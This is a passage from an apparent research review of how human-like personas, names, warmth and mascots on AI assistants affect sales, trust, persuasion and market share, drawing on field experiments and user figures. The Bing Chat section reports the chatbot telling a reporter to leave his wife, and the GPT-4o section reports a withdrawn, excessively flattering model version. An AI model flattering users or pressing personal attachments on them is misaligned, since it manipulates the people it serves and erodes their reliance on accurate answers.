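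The effect seems to have lasted for at least some time. Among 572 drivers who received calls both before and after YunYou adopted the human-like manner, responses were 6.8 points higher afterwards and interest 12.4 points higher. There was no comparison group, and other things may have changed over the same period, but the result is weak evidence against the idea that people respond to human-like cues only while they are new.

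Xu and colleagues found that drivers disclosed more information to the human-like bot, and suggest that drivers trusted it more. The clothing experiment had a similar result, but in both cases the researchers inferred trust from behaviour that could have other causes. For example, drivers might stay on the line and talk more simply because the call feels less awkward.

A voice that works in one setting may not work in another. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls and found no voice that was best overall. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call was made on a weekend.

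### Angry customers and failed service

A human-like bot can put off angry customers, and many people open a company's chat window because something has gone wrong. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, analysed chatbot conversations at a telecommunications company and ran four experiments. Among customers who arrived angry, a more human-like bot reduced satisfaction, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it afterwards. It did not have this effect on customers who weren't angry. The researchers' explanation is that people expect more of a human-like bot, and that angry customers react especially badly when it disappoints them.

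Presenting an AI as the user's partner carries a similar risk. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) finds that presenting AI as a partner rather than a servant backfires after a service failure. The damage was smaller when the researchers emphasized the AI's ability to learn. OpenAI's and Meta's promises that their agents improve with use may therefore, perhaps unintentionally, make users more forgiving of early mistakes.

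A persona that attracts new customers may therefore drive some of them away later, and an experiment that ends at the first sale will not detect this.

### Job titles

The mental-health chatbots Wysa and JoBot offer nearly the same help, but Wysa is labeled a "coach" and JoBot a "psychologist". Yanit (2025) uses this example in *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* to argue that titles are often marketing rather than descriptions of what the software can do.

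Yanit ran experiments with about 300 people each, in which participants rated how willing they would be to use an AI with a particular title. For everyday jobs such as running a home or managing tasks at work, people preferred higher-status titles such as "manager" to "assistant". The same was true of tutoring, where the higher title was "teacher". For managing credit, which participants in a pretest had rated as the most critical task, people preferred "assistant".

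Yanit argues that when a lot is at stake, people look for a helper and feel threatened by a machine that appears to outrank them. In less critical tasks, a senior title makes the AI seem more human-like and therefore more competent. This may be right, but the experiments do not vary the stakes separately from other factors. Each used a different task and some used different titles, so people might be wary of a senior AI in finance specifically but happy with one in some other critical job.

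These are among the few studies that focus on a single label, which makes them useful for judging persona branding. However, they measure people's willingness to use a service in an imagined situation, and no participant had to hand over money or data. The reversal would also make it hard to name a general-purpose agent. The same agent may write shopping lists and compare mortgages, and Yanit's results suggest that no single title suits both tasks.

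### Servants, partners and rivals

Some companies present an AI product as having a particular relationship with its user. *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen on three such relationships. In the first experiment, 634 people looked at a fitness robot in a simulated online shop, which presented it as a servant, a partner or a competitor. People were most willing to buy the servant and least willing to buy the competitor. Lee and Shen think that buyers want to feel dominant over a machine and that a competitor threatens this feeling.

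The partner role did almost as well as the servant role, and few companies would sell an everyday assistant as the customer's rival, so the practical difference between the roles they might choose looks modest. Some highly motivated buyers, however, preferred an AI that challenged them.

A second experiment, with 637 people, varied the shape of a programming robot. Rounded features made the competitor robot seem less threatening than sharp ones, but shape made very little difference for the servant robot, which people already found unthreatening. If the same applies to software, a soft, fluffy mascot will help most with people who are afraid of AI and do little for an assistant that already seems harmless.

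The third experiment, with 643 people, compared friendly jokes with sarcastic ones. Sarcasm made the servant much less appealing, but people seemed to take it as banter when it came from a partner. The two results are compatible because the clothing retailer had approved only inoffensive jokes. A company that wants a cheeky assistant should apparently present it as a colleague rather than a servant, although the partner role is also the one that backfired after service failures.

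### Cuteness

*The role of cuteness on consumer attachment to artificial intelligence agents* (Yim, Cui and Walsh, 2023) reports that users grow more attached to cute AI agents, based on a survey of people who already used one. It attributes this to trust, particularly a belief that a cute agent means well. Attached users reported more satisfaction and commitment, and were more inclined to use the agent often and to buy what it recommended.

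That last finding would interest any company hoping to earn money from purchases made through its agent. But a survey can't show that cuteness caused any of these findings. Someone whose agent has been useful for a year may well have become fond of it, and fond users may describe it as cute. A sample of current users also leaves out people who found a cute agent annoying and gave it up. Yim and colleagues fitted a model in which cuteness leads to attachment, but a good fit does not rule out the reverse.

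### Averages across many studies

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have generally found benefits from human-like bots. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2023) combined 82 samples from 42 articles and found that human-like chatbots improved customers' attitudes and behaviour. It also looked for the "uncanny valley", the unease people may feel about something almost but not quite human, and did not find that human-like chatbots increased negative attitudes. The benefit depended partly on the result of the service, which fits Crolic and colleagues' findings on disappointed customers.

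An average like this one combines names, jokes, faces and typing indicators, and its measures range from liking a bot to intending to use it. It is decent evidence that human-like cues help more often than they hurt, but a product manager couldn't use it to estimate how many more customers a mascot would bring.

Blut and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, pooled data from 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, which they define to include chatbots. They studied whether people who see a robot as more human are more willing to use it. The link depended on the type of robot and service. It also seemed to work mainly through beliefs that the robot was intelligent and useful, and much less through rapport. If so, a character may sell a product largely by making it look more capable, which is worrying when a company can add the character without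 improving the product. But people might also see a robot as more human because it works well.

Customers may not need a bot to seem very human to buy from it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) compared robots, chatbots and algorithms with human staff, using 943 effect sizes from 327 studies. Customers tended to be more sceptical of the machines but bought from them about as readily as from people.

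Gelbrich and colleagues also found that seeming human-like to customers clearly benefited only one of the three types of machine, while recognisably machine-like qualities benefited all of them. Machines are faster than staff, for example, and always available. The researchers caution that studies testing only bots can mislead, because customers also respond better to human employees who use their names. A name may therefore improve customer service generally, rather than by making a machine seem human.

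How carefully customers are thinking may also matter. In Lee and Park (2026), *Do AI traits shape value-in-use across the retail customer journey?*, warmth worked better when shoppers made quick, intuitive judgements, and competence worked better when they thought systematically. This suggests that a warm character most influences people who are paying least attention. The outcome was the value that shoppers got from a retail AI, so it is a guess that the same pattern holds for people who supervise an agent.

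### From shop bots to general assistants

The clothing bot ran on Google's Dialogflow, with hand-written rules for what to say next. It asked the same questions and calculated offers the same way with or without a persona, so the researchers could attribute any difference in sales to the human-like features. That would be harder with a language model, because one instructed to behave like Teddy might also explain the offer better.

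In other ways, a shop bot is a poor guide to an assistant such as a dot or Muse. A seller of old clothes had one short conversation with a bot they had not chosen and could ignore afterwards. Someone deciding whether to renew a subscription has had months to learn whether the assistant works. The field experiments are therefore most useful for understanding first impressions and single requests, such as an agent's request to connect a calendar, and least useful for understanding whether people keep using an assistant.

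Modern assistants also sound far more human than the older bots did. In a test with 54 online workers, the clothing bot with all its human-like features scored 2.97 out of 6 for human-likeness, against 3.93 for trained research assistants doing the same job. A company could argue that a more convincing language model would benefit more from a persona. But a name and a face might also add very little, because even a plain language model converses fluently and calls itself "I". The experiments with older bots can't settle this, because their plain versions sounded much less human than a plain language model does.

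Users may also want different things from the same product. *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?* (2026), a study of AI-powered product search, identifies three groups of users, who saw the AI as a tool, an assistant or an advisor. Usefulness, ease of use and a sense of control predicted intention to buy more strongly in some groups than in others. A persona that pleases someone looking for an advisor could easily get in the way of someone who wants a tool.

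Companies could find out what a character is worth by running an experiment. OpenAI, for example, would have to assign the face or the name at random, keep the model the same and record who was still paying months later. Comparing dot users who keep the face with those who swap it for a plain "O" would not be enough, because people who choose a face probably differ from people who don't. If a name alone raised the share of trial users who subscribe from 5% to 7%, an experiment would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many customers as the clothing retailer had, but a large AI company could recruit them quickly.

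## Have named, characterful assistants gained market share?

Some named, characterful assistants have gained market share, but no public study isolates the effect of a persona on that share. The available evidence consists of user counts, which companies compile in different ways, and a few cases in which a company changed an assistant's name or personality while people were using it.

### The user counts

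Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse had launched about six weeks earlier.

The table compares this with the figures for six other assistants. The ChatGPT figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report, and the Gemini figure comes from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The figures for Claude and Grok come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Microsoft and Apple announced their own figures. The ratings of each assistant's character are rough judgements.

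| Assistant | Usage | Date and origin | Strength of character | How it reaches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion weekly users | December 2026, OpenAI | Weak: technical name, no face unless the user adds a dot | Its own app and website |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion monthly users | October 2026, Google | Weak: the model's name, no mascot | Android phones and Google's other products |
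| Claude | About 245 million monthly users | May 2026, Sensor Tower estimate | Medium: human first name, trained temperament | Its own app and website |
| Copilot | 150 million monthly users, including work and coding products | October 2025, Microsoft | Medium: job-like name, optional animated face | Windows and Office |
| Grok | 117 million monthly users | March 2026, SpaceX filing | Strong: irreverent manner, animated companions | The social network X and its own app |
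| Siri | 1.5 billion requests a day | June 2024, Apple | Medium: name and voice, no face | Built into Apple devices |
| Muse | Over 10 million accounts in two countries | October 2026, Meta | Strong: mascot, voice, avatar | Its own app, heavily advertised |

The two assistants with the weakest characters have the most users, far more than the two with the strongest. This gap doesn't show that characters put people off, because the assistants also differ in how widely they are available. Google can place Gemini on billions of phones, while Muse had been available for six weeks in two countries.

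The figures measure different things. Some count accounts, while others count monthly users, who may have opened the app only once. Sensor Tower estimates app use with the same method for every company. It put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million, a difference about as large as Claude's entire estimated audience.

### Why the table can't settle the question

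The seven assistants differ in capability, price, default placement and launch date as well as persona. With five factors and so few assistants, many explanations would fit the numbers equally well.

Default placement alone can outweigh every other influence on an assistant's market share. Meta AI, the company's older and much plainer assistant, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, according to The News in Data. Meta had built it into WhatsApp and Instagram, so people came across it without looking for it. Meta's Muse has a far stronger character, but people have to download it. Comparing the two assistants' user numbers would therefore mostly show the effect of being built into WhatsApp.

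Price and capability are hard to separate even within one product. Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models they could previously use. Google offered its stronger Gemini 4 Argon only to paying consumers. Two people who say they use Gemini may therefore be using quite different software.

An agent's market share also depends on its access to other companies' services. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its website, so Muse could lose some shoppers for a reason unrelated to its character. The same report describes people who used Muse to cancel forgotten subscriptions or negotiate a cheaper internet bill, which are good reasons to use an agent whatever it looks like.

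Changes over time are a little more informative than totals, because a persona that stays the same can't by itself explain a sudden change in growth. Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimates that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. Claude had had its human name since 2023, so something else must have changed to attract so many new users, though the character may have helped to keep them. Gemini, which didn't add a mascot, grew by 54% in the year to October 2026.

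Most of ChatGPT's recent growth also came before it had cute characters. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) quotes Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT had added 200 million active users in two months to reach 1.2 billion. OpenAI was already citing 1.2 billion in late September, when it had only just launched dots, and its figure was still "over 1.2 billion" in early December. This doesn't show that dots failed, because the figures are rounded and most ChatGPT users did not yet have access to one.

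### From Bard to Gemini

Google launched its chatbot as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. If anything, the change weakened the persona, because "Bard" means a poet and so at least suggested a character, while "Gemini" was already the name of the underlying model.

Usage after Google renamed its chatbot Gemini could reflect other changes as well as the new name. On the day of the renaming, Google also introduced a more capable model for people who paid $19.99 a month, and an Android app that could replace Google Assistant, the phone's existing voice assistant. Two weeks later, it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users found that it produced historically absurd ones.

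Google did not publish regular user counts for Bard, so there is no good baseline for comparison. Figures from its antitrust trial show that Gemini had only about 9 million daily users in October 2024, eight months after Google renamed Bard, and about 35 million in March 2025. Because the fast growth came well after the renaming, a large immediate effect is unlikely, though a small one could easily go undetected in these figures.

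### From Bing Chat to Copilot

Microsoft's chatbot had its most memorable personality by accident. Soon after Bing Chat launched in February 2023, it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which made such episodes much rarer. Most of that personality had gone by the time Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in November 2023.

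Microsoft introduced the new name with a separate website, and added mobile apps and a paid version within about two months. It also gave the name to assistants in Office and Windows, so later totals for "Copilot" cover several products. The consumer version does not seem to have grown much. In April 2025 the technology newsletter Newcomer reported that it had stayed at around 20 million weekly users for a year, while ChatGPT had about 400 million.

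Copilot's bland name probably doesn't explain why more people didn't switch to it from ChatGPT, whose name is just as bland. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so people may have had little reason to leave the product they knew. Default placement in Windows didn't overcome this, which suggests that placement helps less when people can easily open a rival in a browser.

Microsoft tried a character again in October 2025, when it gave Copilot an optional animated face called Mico. Six days later it announced 150 million monthly users across its Copilot products, up from the 100 million it had announced in July. Most of that growth must have happened before Mico appeared.

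### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Unlike the renamings, OpenAI's replacement of the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 changed ChatGPT's temperament but not its name. Many people knew GPT-4o as warm and encouraging, sometimes excessively so, and OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering version in April. These users found GPT-5 colder, and some wrote on Reddit that they had lost a friend.

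Other changes annoyed users too. OpenAI had removed the older models from the menu without warning, so users could no longer choose the one that suited their work. ChatGPT now automatically selected which version of GPT-5 would answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that a fault in this system had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent on the first day. Subscribers also objected to limits on how often they could use the version that reasons at length.

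Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o and others had formed a bond with it. Losing the choice of model was a large part of why individual complaints became a campaign. An assistant with no personality might have provoked some of the same anger if OpenAI had removed it overnight.

Altman promised within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying customers, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer as well, which shows that the protest mattered to the company. ChatGPT still grew from about 700 million weekly users at the start of August to 800 million in early October. New users could have hidden departures in those totals, and OpenAI did not publish cancellations.

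OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People protested again. The model's remaining users appear to have been a small minority, but they may have mattered more commercially than that percentage suggests, because only paying customers could select the model. According to DoNews, OpenAI announced that month that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million individual subscribers. If the 0.1% refers to all 900 million, that is 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of the individual subscribers. At $20 a month each, they would pay about $216 million a year.

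That is an upper estimate, since fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. But the 0.1% excludes people who had already quit and people who liked GPT-4o but never looked for it in the menu. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users by December 2026, so retiring the model did not stop the business from growing. Whether it would have grown slightly faster with GPT-4o is unknown.

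OpenAI could find out more from its own records. Free users lost GPT-4o permanently in August 2025, while paying users lost it for only a few days. Within each group, the company could compare people who had used the model for personal conversation with people who had used it for code. If free users who had used it for conversation left at an unusually high rate, and paying users who had done the same did not, the loss of GPT-4o's temperament would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who pay for an assistant may be more patient with it.

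### Winning users and keeping them

A persona could attract people without keeping them, or the reverse. If an assistant gains the same number of new users every month and loses the same percentage of its existing ones, its audience eventually settles at

*new users per month ÷ share of users who leave each month*

Suppose an assistant gains 10 million users a month and loses 10% of its existing users each month. It would settle at 100 million users. A mascot that raised sign-ups by a fifth would bring this to 120 million, while one that left sign-ups unchanged but cut monthly departures from 10% to 8% would bring it to 125 million. But if the mascot raised sign-ups by a fifth and most of the newcomers joined out of curiosity, monthly departures might rise to 12.5%. The assistant's maker would then report record growth for the first few months, but the assistant would end up with 96 million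 users, fewer than it would have had without the mascot.

Muse's 10 million accounts are some evidence that it attracts users. About 25% of the people who set one up use it every day, according to 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), a Chinese account of the same call with analysts. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users, a respectable number for a new product. More than a quarter of users had also bought something through Muse. Neither figure shows how many would have done the same with a plain agent.

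Zuckerberg added that early users were more likely to stay the longer they had used Muse. This would happen even if nobody grew more attached, because the users most likely to leave go first. Suppose 100 new users include 40 enthusiasts, who leave at 5% a month, and 60 curious people, who leave at 50% a month. If those rates never change, 68% of the group stay in the first month, 75% of those remaining stay in the second, and 82% in the third. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more tasks over time.

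Pi is probably the best example of an assistant that was better at keeping users than attracting them. Inflection AI launched it in 2023 as a kind and supportive companion, and made its personality the main selling point. In March 2024 the company said that Pi had six million monthly users, an average conversation lasted 33 minutes, and about 60% of each week's users came back the next week. That month Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to business customers. Pi's users evidently enjoyed talking to it, but there were too few of them to support a company competing with ChatGPT.

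Data on switching are poor, partly because people can use more than one assistant. Comscore, an audience-measurement firm, tracked what share of Americans' prompts went to each of seven assistants. Rijo reports that ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its sample sizes or margins of error. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes the change to people trying rival products and making them part of their routines.

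ChatGPT's share could have fallen without people abandoning it. Someone who sends ChatGPT ten prompts a day and starts sending another ten to Gemini has halved ChatGPT's share of their prompts. The number of ChatGPT users was still rising, although AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) notes that OpenAI reached a billion later than it had hoped as competition slowed its growth. Gemini gained the most and has hardly any character, so Comscore's figures offer little evidence that people were switching in search of character.

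### An experiment that could measure the effect

A company could test whether a face helps keep customers by showing it to a random subset of them, but this would not measure how much market share the face gains, because a mascot also attracts customers through advertisements and conversation. For example, someone assigned to the plain version may have downloaded the assistant because a friend showed them Jolly, Meta's mascot. That person would still be counted in the plain version's results.

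Meta could avoid this problem by randomising whole cities or regions. It would advertise Muse with Jolly in some and as a plain agent in others, keeping the model, price, permissions and advertising budget the same. It would also need outside panel data on how much people in each region used rival assistants. Otherwise it could not tell whether the mascot's new users had switched from ChatGPT or were new to AI.

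The effective sample size would then depend mainly on the number of regions, because people in the same city influence one another. Suppose adoption normally varies between comparable regions with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and Jolly raises it by half a point. Meta would need about 63 regions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The United States has 210 television markets, so the experiment is feasible for a large company.

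Meta could measure attracting users separately from keeping them by randomising a second time, after people sign up. In every region, half the new users would get the character and half the plain version, regardless of which one they had seen advertised. Differences in sign-ups between regions would measure how well the character attracts people, and differences in six-month retention between the two halves would measure how well it keeps them. A warmer temperament would need its own group, since it also changes the assistant's answers.

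Meta can no longer do this properly with Muse in the United States, because Jolly has already appeared in television advertisements there. It could still do so in a country where Muse has not yet launched.

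## Do human-like cues make people trust and follow an assistant more?

Human-like cues usually make an assistant seem more human, but the larger recent experiments found little or no effect on how much people trust it. Some smaller studies found bigger effects. In one, giving a financial adviser a first name made people about as willing to follow it as to follow their own partner.

In each of these experiments, researchers randomly varied a cue and then measured trust. Some asked for ratings, some asked whether people would act on advice, and one gave people money they could entrust to a chatbot. None counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. The experiments can therefore show that a cue makes people more trusting, but not that it makes their trust less accurate.

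### A voice and the word "I"

Researchers linked voices to trust before language-model chatbots became popular. In one experiment, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a recorded human voice and the name Iris. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) describes this result and reports a test of two simpler cues on a mock language model, with 2,165 American adults.

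Participants all asked the system the same 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. They got the same answers except for the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point on a scale that ran to 25. Participants who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall. They were about as likely as other participants to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

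The word "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may sound like an expert speaking in an answer about a drug dose, but like somebody's opinion in one about a career. They also think many participants may have skipped the opening phrase, which was the same every time.

Participants made a small error of judgement in rating the spoken version as more accurate, since the answers were identical. But the experiment did not compare correct answers with false ones, so it can't show that a voice makes people believe more falsehoods. Cohn and colleagues still recommend using a voice only when the model is likely to be right.

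Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later used the same two cues to compare generations in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. They found that Americans aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older people did and saw it as less human. The voice still raised perceived accuracy by a similar amount in every generation, including the more sceptical youngest one.

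In the 2024 experiment, participants who saw the system as more human also trusted it more, but adding a voice did not raise trust overall. Later research has found the same combination. People can easily mistake the link between seeming human and being trusted for evidence that human-like design builds trust.

### Warmth and competence

Changing an assistant's temperament also changes what it writes, whereas adding a voice does not. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate friendliness from ability. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of both warmth and competence, which gave nine combinations. A second group of participants tried nine combinations of two kinds of empathy: recognising what the user feels and appearing to share the feeling.

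The 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. They rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale after every second exchange. The table shows how much the average rating changed between the lowest and highest setting of each trait.

| Trait | Trust | Human-likeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
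| Competence | +2.3 | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Recognising feelings | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Sharing feelings | No clear change | +0.5 | No clear change |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Appearing to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but did not increase trust. Personal subjects, such as relationships, also made it seem more human without affecting trust.

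Almost all of the gain in trust came from raising the chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium. Raising it from medium to maximal added no detectable trust. The minimally warm chatbot may have seemed cold, in which case part of the result is that people distrust coldness. A company choosing between a polite assistant and an effusive one is roughly choosing between medium and maximal warmth, and the study offers no evidence that people would trust the effusive one more.

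Warmth also made the chatbot seem more competent, by about 0.4 points. Participants might have been mistaken, since friendliness is poor evidence of ability, or the instruction to be warm may have improved the answers. Kadambi and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, so their data can't distinguish these explanations. Participants were probably right to trust the minimally competent version less, because it had instructions to perform badly.

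The participants tried all nine combinations in turn, which made the differences easy to notice. Most people use an assistant with one temperament for months without such a direct comparison, so the effects of warmth and competence may be smaller in ordinary use.

### Two financial advisers with first names

The following two experiments each gave a financial adviser a human first name, which had no effect in one and a large effect in the other.

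Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's image (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or "bot#156") and its writing style (friendly and chatty, or procedural). At the end, the chatbot recommended a particular investment.

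The friendly manner made the chatbot seem more human by 0.29 points out of seven. The photograph added 0.20 points, which was barely distinguishable from chance, and the name added less than 0.01. None of the three cues detectably affected trust in the chatbot's ability or goodwill, and trust did not differ detectably among the eight combinations of cues.

Reani and colleagues still conclude that human-likeness lowers people's sense of risk by increasing their trust, but their evidence is correlational. Participants who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more, and those who trusted its ability more rated the investment as less risky. Participants answered all these questions after the conversation, so those who liked the recommendation may have rated the adviser higher on everything, including how human it seemed.

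Even if the correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, the friendly manner would have raised trust only slightly. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.22 points more trust in the adviser's ability. The friendly manner added 0.29 points of perceived human-likeness, so it would have raised that trust by about 0.06 points (0.29 × 0.22). An experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 points or more. A small effect may therefore exist, but it would be hard to notice in practice.

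The experiment found that the cues did not noticeably increase trust. It could not establish whether the trust people already had was justified, because participants never invested any money or learned how the investment performed.

A name had much more effect in research by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky, described in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026). They asked 298 people in romantic relationships to imagine inheriting $10,000 and to choose between a risky fund and a safer one. Either their partner, an unnamed robo-adviser or a robo-adviser called "Alex" then advised them to switch to the other fund.

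Participants were more willing to follow Alex than the unnamed adviser, and about as willing to follow Alex as they were to follow their partner. Hermann and Alberhasky attribute this mainly to emotional trust, which includes the feeling that an adviser cares about one's welfare.

Alex recommended whichever fund the participant had not picked, so it advised cautious people to take more risk and bold people to take less. The unnamed adviser gave the same advice, so better advice can't explain why people were more willing to follow Alex. But neither fund was a wrong choice, so following Alex was not a mistake.

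The effect of "Alex" may be smaller in a real product. Each group had only about 100 people, so finding no difference between Alex and a partner doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive. Participants read about an imaginary adviser, and the name was one of the few things they knew about it. Some may even have pictured a human called Alex. The people who met David could judge the chatbot by a whole conversation, and its name did not even make it seem more human.

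### A trust game with real money

People who rate a chatbot as highly trustworthy lose nothing if they are wrong, so Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave participants a choice that affected how much they earned. The researchers first surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries who had all used the same chatbot, then ran an experiment with 2,400 other people in six of those countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

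Each participant in the experiment chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told everyone that it was an AI. They varied two sets of human-like cues:

- **Design.** The human-like version had a local equivalent of the name Alex and an emoji of a person. It wrote informally, with emoji, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave quick replies in a neutral, consistent style.
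- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version was factual and kept to the task.

Afterwards, each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot could then return any share of it. For example, if a participant sent 60 points, the chatbot received 180. The participant finished with 130 points if the chatbot returned 90, and with 40 if it returned nothing. Participants gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received.

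Participants rated the version with both sets of human-like cues as more human than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. But they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to each, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They calculated that the data favoured no effect over some effect by about 12 to 1 or more in every comparison. Participants' ratings of their own trust did not rise overall either.

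Participants did send more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the least human-like one, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. In the survey, 76% of people said they would like a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to add human-like cues even if they do not increase trust.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because participants did not think the human-like chatbot was more competent or intelligent. This fits the large effect of competence in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Most of the researchers on the six-country study work for Google, which sells chatbots, and this may be relevant when weighing their argument against blanket restrictions on human-like design. They published their data, so others can check the result.

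The game measured whether people expected a chatbot to share money fairly, not whether they believed what it told them. The researchers had told people that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, which gave them a good reason to be wary however charming it had been. The chatbot had also given them no advice that could turn out to be wrong. The finding is strong evidence against a general increase in trust after a short, casual chat, but weaker evidence about whether people would trust an assistant to check a contract.

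### Differences between countries

In the ten-country survey, participants in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria gave an ordinary chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness, while those in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States gave the same chatbot 3.29. These ratings don't measure how people react to extra human-like cues.

The experiment found that some effects of human-like cues differed between countries. In Brazil, the cues increased people's stated trust, their engagement and their willingness to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the human-like design without the sociable manner reduced stated trust and willingness to use the chatbot again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues speculate that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a human-like machine seems inauthentic because they are more familiar with such machines.

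Designing a product around these results would be unwise. Each version of the chatbot had about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The researchers compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of those comparisons would still look statistically significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

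The explanation for Japan also has a problem, because participants there did not find the version with the most human-like cues clearly more human. Nor did those in Egypt or India, although those in Brazil, Germany and the United States did. If Japanese participants disliked the design, they may have been reacting to the slang, the emoji or the slower replies rather than to a sense that the chatbot was human.

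### An assistant that argued against the experts

An assistant's manner might matter more when it gives an opinion that the user can accept or reject. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for risks they had identified in the project, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the experts' budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment from 0 to 100.

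Participants then discussed the project with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The assistant gave prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and encouraged participants to reconsider. Participants then made both judgements again.

The researchers gave everyone the same arguments but varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant. The warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emoji, while the neutral one did neither. Tailored explanations used analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, while the others were general.

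| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | People who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general explanations | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored explanations | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, general explanations | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored explanations | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The plain assistant, which had neither warmth nor tailoring, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only one of these made the assistant less persuasive, by nearly eight points after adjusting for differences between participants. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

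Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but did not test them. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect that the assistant wanted something from them. Emoji may have made it seem less competent on a serious subject. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer without adding anything to the argument. Tailoring may have seemed odd from a neutral assistant but natural from a warm one, which would explain why warmth and tailoring did better together than either did alone.

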